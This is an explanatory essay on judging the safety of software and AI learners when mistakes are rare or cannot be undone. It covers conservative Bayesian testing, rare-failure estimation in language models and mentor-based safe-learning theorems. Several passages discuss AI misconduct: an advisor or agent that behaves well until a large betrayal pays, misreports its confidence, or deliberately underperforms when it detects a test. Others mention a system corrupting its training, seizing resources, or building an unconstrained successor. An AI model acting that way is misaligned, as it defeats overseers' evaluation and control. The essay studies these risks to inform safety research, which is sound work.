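Engineers who assess safety software faced this problem long before AI developers did. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the target for one protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Assessors usually have evidence besides tests, such as how the developers worked and what analyses of the code found. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but it requires a prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before testing, and few assessors can justify one in full.

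Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only a few such probabilities from the assessor and uses the most pessimistic prior that agrees with them. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), an assessor is 75% sure that a program fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to be confident that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000.

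The worst case puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, which gives good software the least possible credit for passing. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where software that misses the target is most likely to pass. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence = 0.75 × 0.99999^n / (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n).

Confidence rises from 75% to 88% after 10,000 clean tests and reaches 95% after about 20,500. An assessor who starts out only 25% sure needs about 45,000 to reach 95%. These 95% figures are probabilities that the software meets the target, unlike the 95% in the rule of three, but the comparison shows how much the number of tests needed depends on the prior belief.

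Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much extra evidence caution requires. They ask how many failure-free demands it takes before software has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the answer is 46,861. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. They warn that for very strict targets, the assessor's starting probabilities strongly influence the result and so need good evidence of their own.

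### When clean tests lower confidence

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the assessor allows a 5% chance that they are positively correlated, so that one success makes another more likely. In the worst case, the program misses the target but gives the same result in every test, so it passes the whole series with probability 0.9999, however long the series is. In the formula, 0.05 of the 0.25 moves to this program.

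| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are surely independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

With some doubt about whether the tests can detect failures, confidence peaks at about 90% after some 36,000 tests without a failure and then falls towards zero. Good software that fails once in 100,000 demands would get through 300,000 tests without a failure only about 5% of the time. By then the likelier explanation is that the tests cannot detect failures, perhaps because they are too easy or the person checking the results misses errors. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) proves that in its model any such doubt, however small, eventually has this effect.

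Confidence does not collapse if the software may have no faults, since a faultless program is certain to pass. If the chance that it is faultless is 70% and the doubt is the same 5%, confidence levels off at about 93%. A few isolated failures can also help in the long run because they show that the tests can detect them, though each one requires much more testing.

### Two advisors with the same record

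A service desk may worry about how a clerk would handle one particular request, not just how often he fails. Suppose he is either safe or would recommend something ruinous if a customer asked to move the firm's entire reserves, and his advice on ordinary requests is the same in both cases. Until a customer makes that request, his record is also the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the record must treat him the same way.

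Let q be the probability that the rule follows the clerk when the dangerous request arrives. Suppose ignoring good advice loses 1 point and following ruinous advice loses M points. The expected loss is then 1 − q in the world where the clerk is safe and q × M in the world where the advice is ruinous. The worst-case expected loss is smallest when q = 1/(1 + M), which makes the expected loss M/(1 + M) in both worlds. If M is 10,000, the best rule follows the clerk about once in 10,000 times and has an expected loss of about 0.9999 in either world. Always refusing loses at most 1, so the learner gains almost nothing from the rest of the record.

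The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, because a record that is equally likely in both worlds cannot change the odds between them. A learner who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the clerk is untrustworthy still thinks so after he handles 10,000 requests perfectly, but following him is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.01%.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which an unsafe AI model misbehaves only on a hidden fraction of inputs. If that fraction is 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 random tests will all miss it about 90% of the time. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help if the bad inputs are scattered so that every test has the same chance of hitting one.

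An advisor may also choose when to fail. Suppose a dishonest clerk earns one point per request as long as the desk trusts him, and 1,000 requests remain. He would lose by betraying the desk for 500 points but gain by betraying it for 5,000, so his record matches an honest clerk's until he gets a chance that large. A learner that responds to a clean record by assigning more important decisions will eventually give him that chance. Random audits can reveal a single betrayal only after the damage is done.

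*The Confidence Game* (2026) analyses a similar relationship, where a user repeatedly decides whether to delegate a task to an AI agent that reports how confident it is. In the last round, a strategic agent has no reason to protect its reputation, and honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed the reports, an agent facing a hard task could claim high confidence, and the user would take its failure for an honest mistake.

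Only information that differs between the two worlds can show which one the desk is in. If the advisor is a program, the desk could inspect its code or prove that it never recommends certain actions. The desk could also invent a request to move the reserves and see what the advisor recommends, but this works only if the advisor cannot distinguish the test from a real request. Kaur notes that AI models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test, and that if a model adopts one policy for all tests, even a huge number of them would be of little use. Records from identical copies can also help. If the same program has handled 5,000 such requests at other firms without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate on them below about 0.06%. If none of these methods works, the desk can ask a mentor before acting.

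### Heaven or Hell

Sometimes the learner has no record because a single try can determine all later losses. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an example in which one expert always recommends saying a prayer and the other always recommends cursing. The learner stays in heaven and loses nothing as long as it always prays, but cursing once sends it to hell, where it suffers the maximum loss in every later round.

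A learner who knew this would pray. But suppose the effects are reversed in another, equally likely world. The learner can't tell which world it is in until it acts, and then it can't undo its choice. Any learner has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in the first round, so its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is 5,000. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) notes that no algorithm can do better, even if it knows everything about the problem except which action has which effect. Hell is a trap, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines as a state that forces regret to grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

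EXP4 still passes this test under the usual definition of regret. Once the learner is in hell, the praying expert is also evaluated there and loses as much as the cursing one, so the learner's regret against either is at most 1. The failure appears only in policy regret, which compares the learner with one who had prayed from the start.

Exploration can trap a learner permanently even where escape is possible. In a variant by Poland and Hutter, a learner who is in hell at round t can return to heaven by praying t times in a row. Around its 10,000th decision, their algorithm still explores at random about one time in ten. This keeps interrupting the prayers, so the algorithm almost surely ends up in hell for good.

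Plaut and colleagues sort approaches to the problem by their assumptions. The usual assumption is that errors are recoverable. In some other work, the learner has advance knowledge, such as a list of the actions that cause catastrophe or one policy known to be safe. In a smaller body of work, the learner gets outside help.

### Searching for the disaster in advance

"Learning with catastrophes", a 2016 proposal in AI alignment research, gives the learner access to a judge before it acts. The judge can look at any transcript (a full record of what a system saw and did), even an invented one, and decide whether it is catastrophic. The judge is not available during real decisions, and a single real catastrophe counts as total failure.

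With unlimited access to the judge, a simple procedure works. Before each real episode, a search runs the system in every possible situation. If the judge finds a catastrophic transcript, the system trains on it with a penalty, and the search starts again. The real episode begins only when the search finds none. A competent learner needs only a limited number of retraining steps, since it learns something about avoiding catastrophe from each one.

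At the service desk, the search would include requests to move the reserves, so it would distinguish the two clerks. But there are far too many possible situations to search them all, so the practical version uses a second AI system that learns to invent situations in which the first behaves catastrophically. The two play a fixed number of games before each episode. How much a clean result shows depends on how good the second system is. An advisor that can tell the games from real situations could still pass every game.

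The judge is another weak point because a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless. So the proposal requires the judge to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system. It also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. Critics object that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some situations end badly whatever the system does. The judge must therefore blame the system only for bad decisions, or the situations that can arise must be limited. Another objection is that a system sincerely trying to stay under human control might avoid catastrophes without this training.

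### Keeping every mistake small

A related idea from 2021 removes the catastrophes and asks what remains. In the "low-stakes" setting, no small number of decisions matters much, and only average behaviour over long periods counts. Define the value of a decision as the total result if every later decision is good. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to this value, and k the number of rounds before the learner can train on a result. The aim is to finish within a constant multiple of

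ρ × k × √T

of a learner that always decides well. The learner's total shortfall is the sum, over the rounds, of how much worse its choice was than a good one. If each of these gaps is small, ordinary regret bounds apply. Changes in the kind of request do limited harm, because the system performs badly for a while and then adapts.

With ρ = 1, k = 10 and 10,000 requests, the formula gives 1,000. If one decision could lose 1,000 points, ρ is 1,000 and it gives a million. In Heaven or Hell, the first decision determines the reward for the whole run, so ρ is T and the formula gives T × √T, far more than the learner could lose.

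The low-stakes setting is meant to split the alignment problem into finding a good measure of what the system should do and preventing catastrophes. The first is not easy or safe even when stakes are low, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. The formula is proven only for loss functions of a simple shape, which neural networks do not have, so applying it to them rests on an informal argument. The setting also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources, and a record without disasters cannot establish that. One commentator considers the low-stakes part mostly solved but notes that many stories of AI disaster involve a deceptive system acting abruptly, which the setting excludes.

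### Estimating rare failures of AI models

A tester can ask a language model the same question 10,000 times and get a fresh answer each time, which isn't possible with a clerk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one try per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

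Sampling on this scale takes a lot of computation, so the testers use importance weighting. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 10% in the altered one. The testers then count each such answer from the altered model as 0.001 of a failure. The estimate is right on average, and with 500 samples they could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would usually find no failures in 500 tries.

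The method needs the same overlap as evaluating advisors from old records. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely gives the kinds of harmful answer that the original gives. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues instead sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards partly written answers that look likely to turn harmful.

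Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures on untested requests by measuring how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer and extrapolating from the ten riskiest. Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a 10^(−6) chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10^(−4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it shrinks by the same proportion each time the group becomes ten times smaller. The riskiest 0.01% of requests would then each have a chance of at least 1 in 460, and the riskiest 0.001% at least 1 in 60.

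They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method extrapolates from ten requests, so its forecasts are sensitive to which ones are in the test. It also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it cannot cover a new kind of request, such as the one to move the reserves.

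Failures of a kind never seen before are harder still. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives testers an upper limit, updated as testing proceeds, on the chance that the next input causes a new kind of failure, so that they can stop once the limit is low enough. Without assumptions about the inputs, the limit has to depend on the test results. Any limit fixed beforehand would have to be 100%, because the unseen failures could always be spread over too many rare kinds for the test to find. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies limits on the chance that an AI agent completes a dangerous task within a given number of attempts. It warns against treating these limits as unconditional safety claims, because they hold only if the statistical model is right and behaviour in the test carries over to real use, and the audits test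 neither assumption.

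## Asking a mentor before acting when mistakes cannot be undone

An experienced colleague can show a newcomer how to handle a dangerous request without anyone having to find out what the wrong decision would have done. In several lines of research, the learner likewise learns from demonstrations instead of outcomes. It may ask a mentor what to do before acting, and it copies the answer. Success then usually means doing about as well as the mentor.

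Suppose the service desk also handles requests to move money out of the firm's accounts, and can release or hold each transfer. Releasing a fraudulent transfer could ruin the firm, and so could holding a payment its lenders are waiting for. The mentor is the treasurer, who will decide any request the learner sends her. Her time is expensive, so the learner should need her less and less.

### Chances that multiply

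*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this problem as a series of rounds. In each round the learner sees a request and either acts or asks the mentor. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the learner's.

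Suppose the treasurer would never ruin the firm, and the learner decides differently from her on 100 of 10,000 requests. If each of those decisions carries a 1% chance of ruin, the firm survives with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. If each carries a 0.01% chance, the probability is 99%. The average risk per request is tiny in both cases, so the researchers want total regret, rather than average regret, to shrink towards 0 as runs get longer.

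The learner never sees a payoff, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

To need fewer answers over time, the learner must be able to apply an old answer to a new request. The model assumes what the researchers call local generalization. Each request x is a list of n numbers, and for any two requests x and x′,

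|payoff(x, mentor's action for x) − payoff(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where L is a constant. If the treasurer released a transfer of 30,000 euros, releasing a similar one of 30,100 euros is nearly as safe as whatever she would do with it. The assumption fails if the description omits something important. In an example from the team's later paper, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a bad description, and a good one would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know L or the right description, but it must be able to measure how far a request is from earlier ones.

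### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, a learner that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of requests can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The mentor in their construction is perfectly safe.

Suppose a million transfers arrive, each with a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers are spread evenly over that range. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a fair coin flip determines whether releasing or holding is right in each one. The right action never causes ruin. The wrong action's risk of ruin rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, the most that local generalization allows when L is 1. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the mentor's answer about one section gives no information about the next.

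If the learner asks 1,000 times, at least 9,000 sections never get an answer. In those sections the learner can only guess. About half its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of disaster of 1 in 40,000. Over 900,000 such requests, the expected number of disasters is 900,000 × ½ × 1/40,000, or about 11, so the firm has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

The number of sections must be well above the number of questions, so that most sections get no answer, but well below the number of requests. With a million sections, even a learner that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of surviving, because each error would be almost harmless. If the share of requests on which the learner asks shrinks to zero, a long enough run leaves room between the two limits, and the worst-case regret approaches 1. The proof works even if the learner knows L and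 all the requests in advance.

### When the learner asks and when it acts

The construction needs a mentor whose behaviour can follow any pattern. The positive result instead assumes that her policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the opponent cannot choose requests too precisely. The VC dimension is the largest number of requests on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of decisions. If the treasurer releases every transfer below some fixed amount, the VC dimension is 1. In the construction it is 10,000, one for each section, and it grows with the length of the run.

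The algorithm combines Hedge with a test of whether the request is familiar. In place of advisors, Hedge weighs a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. On each request the learner does the following:

1. With a small probability p, ask the treasurer, follow her answer and use it to update Hedge's weights.
2. If it did not ask, let Hedge pick a policy, and note the action that the policy proposes.
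3. Find the most similar earlier request on the list of demonstrations for which the treasurer chose that same action. If it is further away than a threshold r, ask her, follow her answer and add it to the list.
4. Otherwise take the proposed action.

Step 3 uses only demonstrations of the proposed action, because the treasurer's decision to hold a nearby transfer is not evidence that releasing this one is safe.

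The random questions in step 1 limit how often the learner differs from the mentor, and the test in step 3 limits the danger of each difference to L × r. If each request is described by one number and there are a million requests, the recommended settings are p = 10% and r = 1/10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner then makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of about 1 in 10,000, so the total regret is about 1%. It asks about 100,000 times at random and about 10,000 times because a request is unfamiliar.

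With a billion requests, the learner makes about 1,000 mistakes, but the threshold, and so the risk of each mistake, is a hundred times smaller. Total regret falls to about 0.1%, and the learner asks on about 3% of requests instead of 10%. Risk can only accumulate within a run, but the total is lower for longer runs because the learner chooses a stricter threshold for them.

Some assumption like local generalization is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor led to ruin, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, which the researchers prove is impossible even for a class with a finite VC dimension.

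### When an action changes what comes next

A firm wants to do more than avoid ruin. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues add ordinary rewards and let each action affect which state comes next, possibly permanently. They therefore measure policy regret, which compares the learner's performance with how the mentor would have done from the same starting state. The learner still sees neither rewards nor payoffs.

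The proof has three steps, and each turns a learner for an easier problem into a learner for a harder one. Suppose there are a million rounds, one number describes each state, L is 1 and the mentor follows one of eight known policies.

- A learner that saw the mentor's decision every time could manage with at most three mistakes. As in label-efficient prediction, it can instead see the decision in a random 3.2% of rounds, and the limit rises by a factor of 1/0.032, to about 95.
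- The familiarity test, with a threshold of 1/1,000, limits the harm from each mistake to 0.001. The total regret for avoiding catastrophe is then at most 95 × 0.001, or about 0.095.
- Any algorithm with this guarantee also earns high rewards, with a regret of at most about T times as much. That is 95,000 points out of a possible million.

The third step needs no change to the algorithm. The learner never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. If the payoffs are chosen to encode the chances of moving from one state to another, the guarantee implies that the learner visits states with nearly the same frequency as the mentor would. The regret has two parts, one from being in worse states and one from choosing worse actions there. The first is at most T times the catastrophe regret, and the second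 is at most the catastrophe regret itself.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is how many numbers describe a state. The next table shows this expression as a share of T, without constants.

| Numbers describing each state | Share after a million rounds | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10^8 |
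| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

The number of demonstrations needed grows with the dimension of the space because they have to cover it. Placing one within about 0.1 of every point takes about ten demonstrations on a line but about ten billion in ten dimensions. The researchers suggest giving the learner a set of recorded demonstrations at the start. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem in machine learning.

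### An advisor who is safe and sometimes right

A learner that sees only the mentor's decisions cannot find out that a different decision would have been better. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner see rewards too, and compares its performance with that of the best possible policy instead of the advisor's. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take the best action with probability greater than some ε. She may otherwise choose badly, as long as the damage is repairable.

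The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If any hypothesis gives it no chance, the action might be a trap, and the learner lets the advisor decide. In Heaven or Hell, one such decision is enough to tell the learner which world it is in, because the advisor prays in one and curses in the other.

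As the planning horizon grows, the average loss per round shrinks like one over the horizon's fourth root, and the number of delegated decisions grows like the fourth root. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, those are 0.1 and 10 before constants, but the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who finds the best action a tenth of the time, the upper bound on the average loss exceeds 1, the most anyone can lose per round, until the horizon passes about 32 million rounds, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1.

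Kosoy had started from a stricter assumption. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) describes an earlier setting in which only the advisor saw the rewards, and she had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other.

Even the weaker conditions are too strict when a disaster is already on its way. Every delay carries some risk of permanent loss, so an advisor could avoid destroying value only by responding perfectly. Kosoy's essay *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupt, and allows the advisor to lose some value in dangerous ones. In its example, someone must enter a secret code of n binary digits to end the danger, and each step carries a 1/n^5 chance of disaster. The advisor types and deletes digits at random, but she can recognise the right code once it is complete. The learner has a short list of candidate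 codes.

With n = 30, entering the right code takes about 31 steps and carries a risk of about 1 in 800,000. The advisor alone would need about a billion steps, and disaster would be almost certain. The learner can succeed at a task she would fail alone, because it can enter each candidate code and let her judge it. But the proven upper bound on its chance of disaster shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4), which is still 43% at n = 30, ignoring constants.

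### Assuming the worst about anything new

A finite list of hypotheses is a severe restriction. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds, as long as the true world is on it. What happens next in each world may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Their agent ranks possible worlds by their probability given its experience and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those worlds. To decide whether to ask, it randomly draws one possible world and one possible description of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if this result beats the worst-case estimate for its own policy by more than a random margin, or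 if that worst-case estimate is 0.

In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the chance that it asks the mentor falls to 0. The main safety result is that, for any event that a program of limited complexity can recognise, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor has caused it before. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

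Like the example of the safe and the ruinous clerk, the proof uses two worlds with the same record so far, the true world and a copy in which all rewards stop forever once the event happens. Both worlds make the same predictions until then, so the copy's probability relative to the true world's doesn't change. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the worlds the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

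The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Its chance of breaking the rule is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where β is the share of its belief that it considers, w is its initial belief in the true world, and c is the copy's weight relative to the true world. If w is 1% and c is a thousandth, the agent must consider all but one two-millionth of its belief to guarantee that this chance is at most 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise w.

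The agent can still outdo its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever its β. However, it cannot do anything unprecedented, even something good, because the theorem doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. The guarantees about performance and asking the mentor hold only in the limit, and the exact computation is intractable.

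### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect more simply in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could go as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, this happens by the time q reaches 0.2%. A mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) in round t and for increasingly long stretches, so that the agent sees how much reward the mentor's approach earns.

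In the proof of safety, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. If L is at least 2^(K+C), for a fixed constant C, the agent never causes the event unless a mentor has already caused it. Each extra bit of K doubles the L required, so a K of 100 requires an L of more than 10^30.

Raising L weakens the guarantee on performance. The theorem bounds the sum, over T rounds, of the squared gap between the agent's prospects and those of the best mentor. One term of the bound is 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3), but the sum can never exceed T anyway, so at L = 999 the theorem guarantees nothing until T reaches about 2 × 10^20. Random handovers to mentors also decline slowly. If the agent plans about 100 rounds ahead, mentors are still in control roughly 70% of the time after a million rounds, and 4% after a trillion. These are worst-case figures, and the paper calls for experiments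 to see whether a useful compromise exists. The ideal agent is not computable, so any test would need an approximation.

### When the mentor is wrong

All these results assume that the mentor is safe. If the treasurer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the firm on each request, she has a 37% chance of handling 10,000 requests without ruining it, and so does a learner with no regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is trivial if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe. They think it is perhaps better to avoid applications that lack an almost perfectly safe mentor.

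Checking that a mentor is safe enough requires the kind of evidence that is missing for the other advisors. If the firm wants a 95% chance of surviving 10,000 requests, the treasurer's failure rate must be below about 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 of her decisions without a disaster.

A mentor who is right almost always can still teach the learner one fatal action.

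| Method | What it learns from | Standard of comparison | After one mistaken demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity test | mentor's actions | the mentor's whole run | the action passes the test on similar requests |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | mentor's actions, rewards | the best policy | the action counts as safe in that state |
| Pessimistic agent | mentor's actions, rewards | the mentor, from the agent's current position | the event has a precedent, so the theorem no longer covers it |
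| Golden Handcuffs | mentors' actions, rewards | the best mentor, from the agent's current position | protection weakens with each repetition |

Suppose the treasurer, tired, releases one fraudulent transfer and the firm happens to survive. Under the familiarity test, her slip now counts in favor of releasing similar transfers, and only the weights of the policies can still prevent their release. The problem is worse in delegative learning, because the slip eliminates every hypothesis in which she would never have released that transfer, and all the remaining hypotheses treat releasing it as safe.

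In Golden Handcuffs, if L is a thousand times the minimum for an event, the agent cannot cause the event until it has already happened 36 times. This tolerance for repetition is useful for near-disasters but not for a true catastrophe, which happens only once.

The agents that respect precedent may be safer than a fallible mentor, because only the mentor can cause something new. If the treasurer acts on 1,000 of the 10,000 requests, and each still carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the firm has about a 90% chance of surviving, compared with 37% if she acts on all of them. But the learner passes her the unfamiliar requests, on which she is probably more likely to err.

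A mentor may also inherit a situation that she would never have created. A treasurer who is safe when she runs the accounts herself may not be safe if the learner hands them over halfway through a complicated refinancing. Ebtekar and Cohen regard it as an open question how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe after inheriting others' actions. The learner could keep a log of its plans for the mentor to read, but no theorem here covers that. Cohen and Hutter point out a related weakness in schemes where a supervisor watches and intervenes, which is that someone who would never stumble into a dangerous sequence of actions may not recognise one when a machine begins it. Asking for a demonstration demands less of the mentor, since she only needs to know one safe thing to do.

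Manipulation is a harder problem because the familiarity test assumes that the mentor's policy stays fixed. A fraudster who persuades the treasurer to release one transfer has also created a demonstration that he can exploit with similar requests. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened, including attempts to influence her, but their agent is then guaranteed to do about as well as the manipulated mentor. Kosoy's corrupt states come closest to a remedy. Kosoy assumes nothing about the advisor in those states, but the learner has to avoid entering them. Ebtekar and Cohen add that an agent might build a successor without its own constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

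When mistakes can be repaired, bad demonstrations do measurable but limited harm. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated learners that started with data from an expert. A mistaken expert's data were at worst no help, but an adversarial expert, who mostly showed results from a different world, could raise regret above that of a learner with no expert. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves a regret bound for learners that never see rewards. The bound grows with the square root of the gap between the demonstrator's total reward and the best possible total. Neither result covers settings where a single mistake can be ruinous.

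### Several mentors who disagree

Imitation learning research mostly avoids this problem. According to *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), most work in its field uses a single expert and assumes that this expert is reliable and easy to consult. The paper lists a few exceptions, including MEGA-DAgger, which learns from several imperfect experts. Methods that can judge several experts need to observe outcomes, so they can learn about a fatal error only by making it. These include the methods of Dang and colleagues for a changing pool of experts and of Montreuil and colleagues for corrected answers.

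Of the guarantees described here for irreversible mistakes, only Golden Handcuffs covers several mentors. The agent picks mentors at random with fixed probabilities and learns from the rewards they earn. It becomes competitive with the best mentor, although with eight equally likely mentors, one of the largest terms in the bound is 64 times as large as with one. Safety depends on every mentor, because the guarantee stops protecting against an event once any mentor causes it.

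Suppose eight mentors share control of 10,000 rounds equally. Seven of them cause ruin once in a million rounds and the eighth once in a thousand. Over its 1,250 rounds, the reckless mentor has a 71% chance of ruining the firm, while the other seven together have less than a 1% chance. The rewards may look normal until the disaster. If recklessness earns high rewards in the meantime, the reckless mentor is the one whose performance the agent must match.

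The firm could instead require all its mentors to agree before the learner acts. If three mentors each wrongly approve 1% of frauds, independently, only one fraud in a million gets through. But if each also wrongly objects to 5% of good payments, about 14% of good payments will draw at least one objection. The firm then needs a safe way to do nothing, and holding a payment that the lenders are waiting for is not safe. It is also doubtful that the mentors' errors are independent, whether the mentors are people or AI models trained on similar data.

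A learner can manage without a mentor when doing nothing is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* proves that a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret, because a single error can do unlimited damage. The paper's algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones that a mistake could not be catastrophic, and does nothing on the rest. When inputs come from one fixed source, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to start, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.
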